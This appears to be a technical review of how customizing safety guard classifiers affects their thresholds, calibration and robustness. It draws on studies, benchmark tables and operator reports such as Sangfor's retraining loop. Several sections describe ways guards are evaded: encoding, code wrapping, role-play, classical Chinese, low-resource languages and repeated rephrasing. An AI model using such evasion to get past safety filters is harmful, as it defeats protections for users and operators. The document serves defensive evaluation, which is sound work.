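Suppose a released guard's raw scores (differences between two logits) are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 2 for harmful messages and −2 for harmless ones. At a threshold of 0, recall is 97.7% and the false-positive rate is 2.3%.

Suppose fine-tuning lowers every score by 1. Recall at the old threshold of 0 falls to 84.1%, but the ranking of messages doesn't change, and moving the threshold to −1 restores both original rates. If fine-tuning instead moves the two groups closer together, to N(1, 1) and N(−1, 1), recall at 0 is again 84.1%.

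| Guard | Recall at 0 | False-positive rate at 0 | Recall at a 2.3% false-positive rate | AUC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Released | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.7% | 99.8% |
| All scores 1 lower | 84.1% | 0.1% | 97.7% | 99.8% |
| More overlap | 84.1% | 15.9% | 50.0% | 92.1% |

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random harmful message scores higher than a random harmless one. It doesn't depend on the threshold. When the scores of harmful and harmless messages overlap more, the operator can get back to 97.7% recall only by flagging half of all harmless messages.

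*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) reports clear cases of a shifted scale. Shire and Kim studied probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's activations. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the language model and left the probe unchanged. One update of Mistral 7B raised the false-positive rate from 1.0% to 15.1%. Another cut recall from 73.8% to 36.5%. AUC fell by less than 0.6 percentage points in both cases.

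Across 18 such tests, the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one, while AUC never moved by more than 0.6 points. An operator who checked only AUC would have missed these changes. Fine-tuning a guard changes the classifier itself, not just a model underneath it, so these rates don't apply directly to fine-tuned guards. But shifted scores can change a guard's false-positive rate in the same way if the threshold stays fixed.

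*Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) gives an example of overlap between the scores of harmful and harmless items, from safety classifiers for images and text. Thresholds carried over to new data flagged 34–35% of harmless items on average, against a target of 5%. New thresholds lowered this to about 5%, but recall was then only 13% for one model and 7% for the other, which was almost the best any threshold could achieve at the target rate.

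### Resetting the threshold

To reset a threshold, the operator runs harmless messages through the customized guard and picks the score that flags the desired share. With 1,000 messages and a target of 1%, this is the tenth-highest score. Shire and Kim did this in nine of their tests with a 1% target, and the average false-positive rate returned to between 0.98% and 1.02%. Recall didn't always recover. In the Mistral test where false positives had jumped to 15.1%, recall was 39.6% before the update and 35.1% after the reset.

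A single reset of the threshold is less precise than those averages, which cover many random draws. If the threshold is set to flag ten of 1,000 harmless messages, the true false-positive rate could easily be from 0.5% to 1.7%. With 10,000 messages, as in Karne's experiments, the range narrows to about 0.8% to 1.2%. The messages also need to resemble local traffic, or the rate will be wrong for the operator's users.

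The prompts used to set the threshold must also be harmless. When Shire and Kim put ten high-scoring harmful prompts among the 1,000, those ten had the highest scores, and the new threshold caught only 0.6–1.7% of harmful prompts. The bank could probably use unlabelled traffic, since only one message in 1,000 is harmful on average, but not during a wave of attacks.

Every threshold needs resetting, including any that sends borderline messages to human reviewers. Storing thresholds as logits is also safer. Karne had to raise one threshold to 0.9995, which becomes 1 in software that rounds scores to three decimals.

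If the customized guard still has lower recall after the reset, it has probably become worse at ranking harmful examples above harmless ones, although the confidence interval for recall will be wide if there are few harmful examples.

### Released guards were already poorly calibrated

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guards on 12 public datasets in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, the main early study of guard calibration. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% for prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for responses (MD-Judge). Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions with more than 90% confidence, far more often than their accuracy justified.

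Calibration also depended on which model wrote the text. On responses to jailbreak attempts (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), Llama Guard's ECE averaged 31.7% across ten models, ranging from 10.5% for Llama 2's responses to 49.4% for Solar's. Some of this spread may be noise, because small samples tend to inflate ECE. Even so, an operator that switches to a different chat model may change what its guard's scores mean, even if the guard itself stays the same.

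High accuracy didn't ensure good calibration either. On jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8 and an ECE of 34.9%.

Later measurements are somewhat better but vary with the test, so operators can't rely on a single calibration error for any guard. Hu found an ECE of 7.6% for Aegis, 9.2% for WildGuard, 15.5% for Llama Guard 3 and 17.8% for ShieldGemma, although Aegis and WildGuard had trained on data that overlapped with some of the tests. In *Safety Reconstructed*, the lowest average error was 8.75%, for a new model called LLaDA-Guard. Qwen3Guard was among the most accurate guards there, but it was more often wrong with over 90% confidence.

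### What fine-tuning did to calibration

The best direct evidence comes from *UniGuard*, which fine-tuned the smallest Qwen3Guard on 1,000 safety cases, each rewritten in several formats such as a prompt, a conversation and a log of an AI agent's actions. The released guard had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 2–9% on eight standard tests, but 40–49% on three tests with unfamiliar formats or policies.

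Fine-tuning doesn't have to damage calibration. The fine-tuned guard's expected calibration error (ECE) was 6–10% on the three unfamiliar tests, and its average ECE on the standard tests changed by only 0.04 percentage points. Training included a penalty that compared the guard's confidence about a case in one format with how reliably it judged the same case in the other formats. The penalty was larger for overconfidence than for underconfidence.

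Without the penalty, F1 on the unfamiliar tests was about the same, but expected calibration error (ECE) was 25–38%. Two customized guards can therefore be equally accurate but differ greatly in how well their scores are calibrated. The published results for standard tests cover only the version with the penalty, so they don't show how ordinary fine-tuning would have affected calibration on those tests.

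In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) fine-tuned a small Polish classifier from a general language model and found that its scores fell sharply on unfamiliar text. The average score for crime-related messages was 0.83 on familiar text but 0.19 on 520 harmful requests written as commands to a chatbot. Scores for sexual content and self-harm fell almost as far. AUC stayed above 0.9 for those two categories, so they concluded that the scale had shifted but the ranking was mostly intact.

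The data don't fully support that conclusion. All 520 requests are harmful, so the AUC figures measure how well the classifier distinguishes one kind of harm from another, but not whether it still ranks harmful requests above harmless ones.

### How training moves the scores

A guard trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages learns scores that suit that mix. By the prevalence formula given earlier, its logits would be 6.9 too high on the bank's traffic. If the bank fine-tuned the same guard on raw traffic, training would push the scores down towards the real frequencies. Either guard could rank messages well, but a threshold chosen for one would be badly wrong for the other.

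*Calibrate* (2022) found that balancing a dataset by discarding examples of the common class made predictions of the rare class severely overconfident and predictions of the common class severely underconfident. Keeping the natural mix can also lead to poor calibration when data is limited. In simulations with 1,000 examples and 500 features, *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) found that calibration got worse as the rare class got rarer.

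Training a guard for several epochs (passes through the training data) tends to make it overconfident. Even after the guard classifies every training message correctly, it can reduce its loss by making its logits larger in magnitude. For example, doubling a logit from 2 to 4 raises the score from 0.88 to 0.98 without changing the verdict. Scores on new messages also become more extreme, including on messages the guard gets wrong.

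None of these studies isolates the effect of the number of epochs, and even a short run can change scores substantially. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral 7B for 25, 100 and 400 steps while keeping the probe fixed. With safety-related training data, the false-positive rate in the worst-affected layer was 21 times its target after 25 steps and 10 times after 100. With Alpaca's everyday instructions, it was at most 1.6 times the target after 25 steps. Each figure comes from a single training run.

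**Hard labels.** Suppose seven of ten labellers call a message harmful. If the training label is 0.7, the loss is lowest when the guard's score is 0.7. If the operator records the majority vote as 1 instead, the loss keeps falling as the score approaches 1. The guard then learns to give scores near 0 or 1 to messages that divided the labellers. Recording one randomly chosen labeller's verdict for each message would preserve the disagreement on average over many similar messages, at least until the guard memorised individual labels.

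### Recalibrating the scores

Recalibration fits a function that converts the guard's raw scores into better probabilities, without changing the guard's weights. The three standard methods differ in how flexible that function is.

*Temperature scaling* divides the logit difference *z* by one fitted number, *T*:

$$s' = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z/T}}$$

A *T* above 1 moves every score towards 0.5, which reduces overconfidence. No score crosses 0.5 and the ranking stays the same.

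*Platt scaling* fits a slope *a* and an offset *b*:

$$s' = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(az+b)}}$$

The offset in Platt scaling lets it correct a shift in the scores. For the earlier guard whose scores all fell by 1, the correct log-odds of harm are 4*z* + 4 if half of the messages are harmful, and Platt scaling can match this exactly. At *z* = 0 the true chance of harm is 98%, but temperature scaling leaves the score at 0.5 for any *T*.

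*Isotonic regression* fits a staircase of any shape that never goes down. It can correct irregular errors, but all messages on the same step get the same score, which limits the choice of threshold. In one case in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026), a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless images could do so with the original scores, but could flag only 2.5% after recalibration because of tied scores.

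More flexible methods need more labels. Hu fitted one temperature per general-purpose model on about 700 items, half of them harmful, and cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. A few hundred items with many examples of each label should also be enough for Platt scaling. Isotonic regression needs more because it estimates a separate frequency for each step. Estimating a frequency near 50% to within 10 points takes about 100 items, so ten steps would take about 1,000.

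For rare harms, the number of harmful messages in the labeled sample matters more than the sample's total size. Even with 100 harmful messages, Platt scaling can at best estimate the overall odds of harm to within about 20%. The bank would have to label about 100,000 randomly chosen messages to find that many. It could instead label a larger share of the high-scoring messages, as long as it gave each one less weight to correct for the oversampling.

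Another method, contextual calibration, needs no labeled data. It runs the guard on a blank message, then divides the probability of each label on a real message by that label's probability on the blank one. Liu and colleagues found that this lowered Llama Guard's average expected calibration error (ECE) on prompts from 28.5% to 25.8% but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%. WildGuard gave the blank message a 99.5% chance of being safe, so the correction multiplied WildGuard's odds that a message was harmful by about 200.

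### Why a local fit says little about rare harms

Recalibration often fails to carry over to data unlike the data used to fit it. When Liu and colleagues fitted a temperature for Llama Guard on XSTest, its expected calibration error on XSTest fell from 20.5% to 9.4%, but its average error on the other six prompt datasets fell only from 29.8% to 29.1%. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, image classifiers recalibrated to flag 5% of harmless images flagged 5–6% of them on the original benchmark and 17–20% on another.

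Górski and colleagues had a similar problem. Platt scaling and isotonic regression, fitted on familiar text, raised average F1 on unfamiliar requests only from 0.18 to 0.22. For a later version of the classifier, they fitted temperatures and thresholds on 172 of the unfamiliar requests and reached 0.70 on the rest. They concluded that temperature scaling transfers where the other methods don't, but the comparison is unfair because only temperature scaling was fitted on unfamiliar requests.

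The 172 requests also included no harmless text, and the resulting settings flagged every harmless message as crime. Refitting with harmless messages reduced the share flagged to 5.5%, but F1 on the unfamiliar requests fell to 0.50.

Fitting the guard to the bank's traffic would leave the opposite gap, because that traffic contains plenty of harmless messages and fraud but very few threats. Suppose the customized guard's raw scores follow N(2, 1) for fraud, N(−1, 1) for threats and N(−2, 1) for harmless messages. A threshold of 0 would then catch 97.7% of the fraud but only 15.9% of the threats.

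Recalibration would give most of the threats a very low score. That score would be accurate, since nearly all messages with similar raw scores are harmless. The guard can therefore be perfectly calibrated on local traffic and still miss most threats. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help much, because catching 97.7% of the threats would mean flagging 84% of harmless messages. The bank would need labelled threats from outside its own traffic to discover the problem.

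## Does a customized guard model still cope with rephrasing, new formats and attacks?

How well a customized guard copes with rephrasing, new formats and attacks depends mostly on its training data. Training it on the same case in many wordings or formats tends to make its verdicts more consistent, while narrow training data can make it easier to evade. Released guards already cope poorly with such changes and attacks, so customization may start from a weak model.

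### Ordinary variation and deliberate disguise

A customer who threatens the bank's staff might write in Spanish, misspell many words or paste the threat into a long email thread without trying to fool the guard. Other users reword a message because the guard blocked it, and keep trying until a version gets through.

The same weakness matters far more when someone is looking for it. Suppose 2% of the ways to phrase a harmful request get past the guard. A user who picks one phrasing at random has a 2% chance of success, but one who tries 100 independent phrasings has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Average recall on a varied test set is therefore a fairly good measure of how the guard handles ordinary variation, but it overstates the protection against a persistent attacker.

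### How well released guards cope

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested six released guards on AI responses and paraphrases of them. Among responses that a guard had confidently rated safe, fewer than 1% had a paraphrase that it rated unsafe. Among those it had confidently rated unsafe, 36–75% had a paraphrase that it rated safe, depending on the guard.

Some of those changes were probably justified, because the paraphrases didn't always keep the original meaning. One turned "Don't let anyone in" into a sentence about preventing unauthorized access. A small language model both wrote and checked the paraphrases.

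*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared released guards on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Many of the new prompts presented a harmful aim as research or business. Every guard was less accurate on the new prompts, by between 6.5 points (Granite Guardian 3.2 5B) and 57.2 points (Qwen3Guard 8B).

For some guards, the drop in accuracy greatly overstates the loss of recall. About 38% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones, so a guard that rarely flags anything looks better on the public set. Young's totals are detailed enough to work out recall to within a few points:

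| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 48–49% | 19–26% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard's recall fell by more than half. Llama Guard 3's accuracy fell by 26 points, but its recall was already very low and fell little or not at all.

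Young suggests that developers may have trained their guards on some of the public prompts, but acknowledges that the data can't prove this. The new prompts are also subtler, and some are arguably harmless. In one, a person claiming to work for a vendor asks how to access the company's vendor database. Whether a guard should flag that depends on the operator's policy, so part of the drop may reflect a disagreement about rules.

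Granite Guardian's small drop isn't good evidence of robustness either. It flagged 49.9% of all the harmful prompts and labelled 12.5% safe, which suggests that it gave no readable verdict on the rest. Young found that both Granite Guardian and Nemotron sometimes answered a prompt like a chatbot instead of classifying it, so guards can evidently fail this way without any customization.

*GuardNet* (2026) reports a more extreme drop for a detector with 184 million parameters. The detector's F1 was 1.000 on a test that overlapped with public data and 0.000 on 200 unseen prompts. But its purpose is to find prompt injections, and the unseen prompts were ordinary requests, half of them harmful, so the zero may only reflect a test designed for a different task.

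*AdaptiveGuard* offers a cleaner comparison for deliberate disguise because it used the same requests with and without disguise. An 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard caught 72% of 100 harmful prompts when they were plain, 50% when a template of instructions surrounded them, 20% when they were inside computer code, and 12% when they were encoded. Some of these misses may matter less in practice, since an encoded request is dangerous only if the AI system behind the guard can decode it.

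A guard's accuracy can also depend on the instructions that surround a message. Young tried seven instruction templates and found that ShieldGemma 2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, while Qwen3Guard 8B's varied by only one point. An operator that rewrites a guard's instructions could therefore change its accuracy a lot, even if its weights stay the same. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes of a model's activations perform poorly on very long inputs and conversations of several turns.

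### Effective robustness

Models that do better on familiar data usually do better on unfamiliar data too. To find out whether a model is unusually robust, researchers subtract the accuracy they would expect on unfamiliar data from the accuracy it actually achieves. The difference is called effective robustness:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{out}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{in}}(f)\big)$$

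Here $\text{acc}_{\text{in}}$ is accuracy on familiar data, $\text{acc}_{\text{out}}$ is accuracy on unfamiliar data, and β is a curve fitted to the results of many ordinary models. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, fitted such curves for image classifiers. With the ImageNet test set as familiar data and ImageNetV2, a later re-creation of it, as unfamiliar data, they found

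$$\log\frac{\beta(a)}{1-\beta(a)} = 0.9225\,\log\frac{a}{1-a} - 0.4896$$

A model with 80% accuracy on ImageNet should get about 68.8% on ImageNetV2. If it gets 72%, its effective robustness is 3.2 points. Suppose further fine-tuning raises its accuracy to 85% on ImageNet and 75.2% on ImageNetV2. The curve predicts exactly 75.2%, so its effective robustness falls to zero, even though it classifies more ImageNetV2 images correctly than before.

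Andreassen and colleagues observed this pattern repeatedly. In models pretrained on large, varied datasets, effective robustness rose early in fine-tuning, peaked, and then shrank. By the end of fine-tuning, it had vanished on ImageNetV2, although some remained on two other test sets. Models trained from scratch never had much effective robustness at any point in training.

Adding a round of fine-tuning on a smaller dataset before the final round lowered the peak by about a point. A customized guard has a similar history, since its developer fine-tunes a general language model before the operator trains it again. It is uncertain whether the same loss occurs in text classifiers.

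Reducing forgetting didn't preserve effective robustness. When Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet model on a dataset of small images, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39%. Replay, which mixes the earlier training data back in, kept accuracy at 63%, but effective robustness was no higher than without replay. By analogy, an operator that adds the developer's data to its own might preserve the guard's detection of known harms without improving its detection of unfamiliar ones.

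Fine-tuning can affect a model's resistance to attacks differently from its accuracy on unfamiliar data. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned image models in seven ways and attacked them with tiny pixel changes. On one dataset, accuracy under attack peaked at about 25% after 400 training steps and then fell to about 10%, while ordinary accuracy reached about 90%. Without attacks, accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of image closely followed ordinary accuracy. An operator that tests only natural variation could therefore miss a growing weakness to attacks.

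These losses may be partly avoidable. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes an experiment in which Wortsman and colleagues averaged the weights of an image model before and after fine-tuning. The resulting model had an average accuracy of 77.4% on five unfamiliar test sets, compared with 68.6% for ordinary fine-tuning, and was also slightly more accurate on familiar images.

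There is less evidence from text. *From Confusion to Clarity* (2026) found that small fine-tuned text classifiers did best on clean data but got much worse when the test inputs were perturbed. Karne's fine-tuned Qwen3Guard gained far more recall on requests resembling its training data than on outside datasets. This gap looks like a loss of effective robustness, but measuring that loss would require fitting a curve to many guards.

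### Training on many wordings

Customization can also make a guard more robust. Pinneri and Louizos trained LoRA weights so that a guard would give similar scores to all paraphrases of a response, without using safety labels. For each set of paraphrases, they chose a target score from the guard's own scores and trained the guard to score every paraphrase closer to it.

Using the average score as the target made verdicts more consistent but pushed scores towards "safe", and accuracy on a separate safety test fell. Pinneri and Louizos instead used a lower target when a few paraphrases looked much safer than the rest, and a higher one when a few looked much less safe. This method cut the average rate of changed verdicts by 45–81%. Accuracy rose by 1–3 points for five of the six guards and barely changed for the other.

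The improvement was less consistent on styles missing from the training data, such as legal jargon and pirate talk. All six guards changed their verdicts on fewer of the responses confidently rated unsafe, but three changed their verdicts on more of those confidently rated safe. The method also relies on the guard's existing judgement, so if a guard misses most phrasings of a harm, training it to be consistent could teach it to miss the rest.

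Pinneri and Louizos also report that temperature scaling reduced the share of changed verdicts among ShieldGemma's uncertain scores from 50% to 3%. Temperature scaling never moves a score across their threshold of 0.5, so the drop comes from a change in which scores count as uncertain, not from more consistent verdicts.

### Training on many formats

*UniGuard* applied a similar idea to message formats. It rewrote its 1,000 safety cases in several formats and fine-tuned the smallest Qwen3Guard on the resulting 8,482 examples. The training used the calibration penalty and contrastive learning, which pulled the model's internal representations of the same case in different formats closer together and pushed representations of different cases apart.

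The table shows F1 on three tests. ATBench contains logs of AI agents using tools, PolicyGuardBench pairs agent logs with written policies, and DynaBench pairs other interactions with policies.

| Guard | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 7.3 | 59.5 | 13.2 |
| PolicyGuard-4B | 7.1 | 87.6 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, ordinary fine-tuning on the new data | 46.7 | 55.0 | 65.5 |
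| UniGuard 0.6B | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |
| UniGuard 0.6B with added policies | 66.5 | 70.3 | 75.3 |

PolicyGuard-4B shows the risk of specialization. Built to detect policy violations, it had the highest score on PolicyGuardBench but one of the lowest on ATBench. Varied training data helped a lot even with ordinary fine-tuning, and contrastive learning added to the gain. Learning new formats had little effect on UniGuard's performance on standard prompts and responses, where its F1 stayed within about a point of the released guard's.

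The added policies came from PolicyGuardBench's own training data, and they helped mainly on that benchmark. The guard seems to have improved at handling similar policies, but not much at following policies in general. An operator that trains a guard on its current policy therefore can't count on the guard to adapt when that policy changes.

F1 can also make these gains look larger than they are. On a test where half the examples are harmful, a guard that flags everything scores an F1 of 66.7, so a score near that level means little without the false-positive rate. None of the tests was designed specifically to measure resistance to attacks.

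### Detecting unfamiliar prompts and retraining

AdaptiveGuard is designed to detect new attacks as they arrive and learn from them. It is a 137-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2. Its developers trained it on short prompts from the Aegis dataset and used a separate collection of jailbreaks to help it distinguish familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

To judge how unfamiliar a message is, the detector takes the message's features $f(x)$, a list of numbers from the guard's second-to-last layer. It then calculates their distance from the average features of safe training prompts and of unsafe ones:

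$$d_c(x) = \sqrt{(f(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_c)}$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average for class *c* (safe or unsafe), and Σ describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. This measure, the Mahalanobis distance, scales differences by normal variation. If the features are independent, a difference of 6 counts as 1.2 in a feature with a standard deviation of 5, but as 6 in one with a standard deviation of 1. The detector flags a message as unfamiliar if its distance to the nearer average exceeds a cut-off that 99% of the training prompts fall below.

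On 1,050 disguised harmful prompts and 954 familiar ones, the detector had a recall of 95.5% and a precision of 96.8%, which implies that it misclassified about 3.5% of the familiar prompts as unfamiliar. At that rate, the bank's detector would flag about 35,000 ordinary messages a month as unfamiliar.

AdaptiveGuard's LoRA weights were then trained on the detected prompts, one at a time. It typically reached its best recall on a new type of attack after two updates, while Llama Guard took four. After the updates, AdaptiveGuard's F1 on the 954 familiar prompts was about 85%, compared with 80% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard.

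AdaptiveGuard's F1 changed by no more than 0.4 points during the updates, which suggests that it forgets little. The five-point gap is poor evidence that it forgets less, because the familiar prompts came from the dataset it had trained on, which gave it an advantage before any updates.

When the developers updated all of AdaptiveGuard's weights instead of using LoRA, it caught every test attack, but its F1 on familiar prompts fell to 80.0%. A guard that flagged everything would have scored 80.3%, since 640 of those prompts were harmful and 314 were harmless. The fully fine-tuned guard may therefore have been flagging almost everything. Every prompt in the updates was harmful, so the training didn't penalize it for flagging harmless ones.

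The LoRA version could have a milder form of the same problem, but the developers didn't test it on unfamiliar harmless prompts. One of their ten disguises was translation into a language with little training data. If the guard learns to treat the language itself as a sign of harm, it will also block ordinary customers who write in it. An operator would need to have people label the unfamiliar messages, then train the guard on the harmless ones as well as the harmful ones.

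The detector also can't recognise a new kind of harm if the message looks ordinary. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested it at the security company Sangfor, and it never triggered on two new harm categories. Even for attacks the detector does catch, there is limited evidence that the guard retains what it learns. In a run through all ten attack types, the developers appear to have tested each type right after training on it, which doesn't show whether the guard still caught the earlier ones at the end.

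### Attacks on a guard trained on local traffic

None of these experiments trained a guard on one operator's ordinary traffic and then had people try to defeat it. Hossain and colleagues found that WildGuard's attack success rate rose after fine-tuning, but they didn't train it on labelled traffic, so their experiment doesn't fill this gap.

Karne's results are more relevant to operators, because Qwen3Guard lost recall on adversarial prompts after training on labelled requests. But those requests didn't come from a single operator, and the adversarial prompts were fixed in advance. A real attacker would adjust each attempt based on the customized guard's responses, so the guard could lose more recall in practice than it did in these tests.

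Attackers can also download the released guard and practise attacks on it. Customization changes the guard's verdicts, so it might make some of those attacks fail, or it might leave most of them working and add new weaknesses. To find out, researchers would need to test the same attacks on the released and customized versions, then let attackers adapt to the customized one.

The effect of local training on other languages is also unclear. Karne's average over the outside tests doesn't show results for translated prompts separately. A bank that trains its guard mostly on English messages would need to test it in each of the other languages its customers use.

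## What have operators reported from customized classifiers in use?

Most published reports describe better detection on the operator's own traffic. Few cover harms outside that traffic, and almost none give recall from live use. The fullest account comes from Sangfor, a Chinese security company. The company's classifier kept its scores on general tests through six rounds of retraining, probably because every round included the earlier data.

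### From public data to production traffic

OpenAI trained on its own traffic because classifiers trained on public data did badly on its customers' prompts, which were usually much longer than the tweets and Wikipedia comments in public datasets. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of training a moderation classifier on about 90,000 public examples, then adding 69,000 synthetic ones, then 60,000 labelled messages from production. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve on production traffic.

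| Category | Public | Public + synthetic | Public + synthetic + production |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sexual content | 0.698 | 0.726 | 0.943 |
| Hateful content | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Violence | 0.490 | 0.532 | 0.640 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |

Production data helped in every category, most of all self-harm. Part of the gap probably arose because academic datasets define harm differently.

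The figures for rare harms may be imprecise. In random samples of traffic, 0.09% of messages involved self-harm and 0.03% were hateful threats. The validation set had about 5,500 messages, so at those rates it would contain about five self-harm messages and one or two threats. OpenAI may have added more harmful messages to the set, but the published description doesn't mention it.

Finding rare harms to train on was also difficult. OpenAI's team used its current classifier to score 500,000 production messages, then chose about 2,000 to label, some at random, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5. This raised the share of self-harm messages from 0.09% to 1.85%. But harmful messages that the classifier confidently scored as safe could be chosen only at random, and they are very scarce in a random sample. The method therefore finds more of the harms that the classifier already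 partly recognises.

OpenAI's classifier also learned shortcuts, as fine-tuned guards do. One version gave high hate scores to text containing "#", probably because many of its hateful training examples were tweets. People trying to break the model found this before release, and the team corrected it by changing the mix of training data.

Unlabelled traffic only partly substituted for labels. Training the classifier to represent public and production messages similarly raised its self-harm result from 0.063 to 0.281 without any production labels. Once the team had production labels, the same technique added only 0.011 for self-harm and lowered the result for hateful content from 0.843 to 0.818.

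Markov and colleagues warn that public academic data can reduce performance once an operator has enough labelled production data. Dropping the public data makes sense if the only goal is accuracy on current traffic, but it may also remove the operator's only examples of harms that its users rarely mention.

### Sangfor's retraining loop

Sangfor sells a 1.7-billion-parameter guard model that screens traffic for business customers. The company trained the original version on about 200,000 Chinese and English records, most of which its security team made to meet clients' requirements. From April to June 2026, it retrained the guard as new threats got through.

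Ming and colleagues describe six of these rounds. Three dealt with disguised harmful requests, which were rewritten in classical Chinese, framed as role-play, or expressed as mathematical equations. The other three dealt with new kinds of harm: false claims about which country a territory belongs to, dangerous safety advice, and help with gambling.

A round begins when the security team confirms a problem and collects at least 30 examples. The company learns of new disguises from customer feedback, research papers, security forums and its own attempts to defeat the guard. It usually learns of new kinds of harm from customers, such as a bank that noticed requests for gambling advice getting through. Software also compares live messages with their ten nearest training examples and looks for clusters of at least 30 unusually distant messages.

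The invented bank's 30 rare harmful messages a month cover threats, weapons, suicide and other subjects, so messages on any one subject could take months to reach that minimum and form a cluster. The software would also fail to detect a missed message that closely resembled the training data.

Once the team has confirmed a problem, several language models write about 4,000 new training messages, half harmful and half harmless. For a new kind of harm, the harmless messages cover the same subject, so the guard can't get the right answer just by recognising the subject. One harmful example is a question about which staking system is more scientific for Sic Bo, a dice game, and one harmless example is a question about how banks can detect illegal flows of money.

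Another model checks the labels against the security team's description of the threat. Sangfor then selects part of the batch, trains a new guard and tests it. A round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. The company's earlier manual process took 40 to 90 hours.

The loop dealt with 14 of 15 threats in two months. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data. The loop failed twice to deal with it before people took over. Ming and colleagues think this happened because the models that generate the training messages write poorly in such languages.

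### One-sided errors

Before retraining, the guard's mistakes varied widely with the type of threat. It caught only 42.6% of the gambling requests in Sangfor's test set. It caught 97.4% of harmful role-play prompts but also flagged 66.9% of harmless ones. These may have included prompts like Sangfor's example of a Roman fire chief ordering an evacuation.

F1 scores obscure this difference. The guard's F1 was 84.1 on role-play and 52.4 on gambling, which makes role-play look like the smaller problem, but a guard that flagged every role-play prompt would score 79.7.

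These rates also don't describe Sangfor's ordinary traffic. According to Ming and colleagues, the test sets contain harmful messages that the guard let through and harmless ones that it wrongly flagged, plus some harmless messages written by the security team. The version tested can't have missed all the harmful messages, since its recall on harmful role-play prompts was 97.4%. Still, any selection of past mistakes makes the old guard look worse than a random sample would, and so makes the improvement look larger.

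Sangfor uses the current guard's errors to choose training data. The guard classifies each new message eight times, with some randomness in its output. A message counts as hard if the guard gets it wrong even once or if its average confidence is 0.8 or lower. Sangfor keeps every hard message. It adds one easy message for every four hard ones in the class where the guard makes more mistakes, and one for every two in the other class.

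For role-play, the published totals imply 1,104 hard harmless messages and 570 hard harmful ones. Sangfor would then add 276 easy harmless messages and 285 easy harmful ones, for a total of 2,235. Most of the messages are still harmless, which counters the guard's tendency to flag too much, but the easy harmful ones reduce the imbalance.

Ming and colleagues compared this selection with several alternatives:

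| Training messages kept | Gambling recall | Gambling false-positive rate | Role-play recall | Role-play false-positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (original guard) | 42.6% | 17.8% | 97.4% | 66.9% |
| Whole batch | 96.9% | 2.0% | 97.6% | 1.4% |
| Hard only | 89.9% | 8.8% | 89.4% | 3.1% |
| Hard, with more easy ones on the weaker side | 96.6% | 8.0% | 95.3% | 1.4% |
| Hard, with more easy ones on the stronger side | 98.9% | 1.5% | 97.7% | 1.7% |

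Dropping the easy messages lowered recall and raised false positives on both tests. Ming and colleagues report a loss of 8 to 9 F1 points, which is correct for gambling (8.6 points), but the loss on role-play was about 5 points. The F1 they give for role-play, 89.37, is identical to the recall and is apparently a copying error. With 1,260 harmful and 643 harmless messages in the test set, the recall and false-positive rate in their table give an F1 of 93.6.

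A smaller training set can't fully explain the damage. Keeping more of the easy messages on the weaker side gave the gambling round 2,980 messages, more than the 2,740 in Sangfor's preferred selection, but the false-positive rate was still 8.0%.

Many operators collect training data from their guard's known mistakes, which they find through customer complaints and later reports of harmful messages. This is close to training only on hard messages. Sangfor's results suggest adding examples that the guard already gets right, although they cover only two threats and apparently one training run for each setting. Selecting examples had little advantage over using the whole batch. Its main benefit was a smaller training set, which matters because Sangfor reuses the data in every later round.

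### Did the guard keep its earlier skills?

In each round, Sangfor starts again from the general language model rather than the previous version, and trains all the weights on every set of messages kept so far, presumably including the original 200,000 records. The six rounds added roughly 12,000 to 17,000 messages, so new threats would make up less than a tenth of the total. This is much milder than fine-tuning a released guard on local traffic alone.

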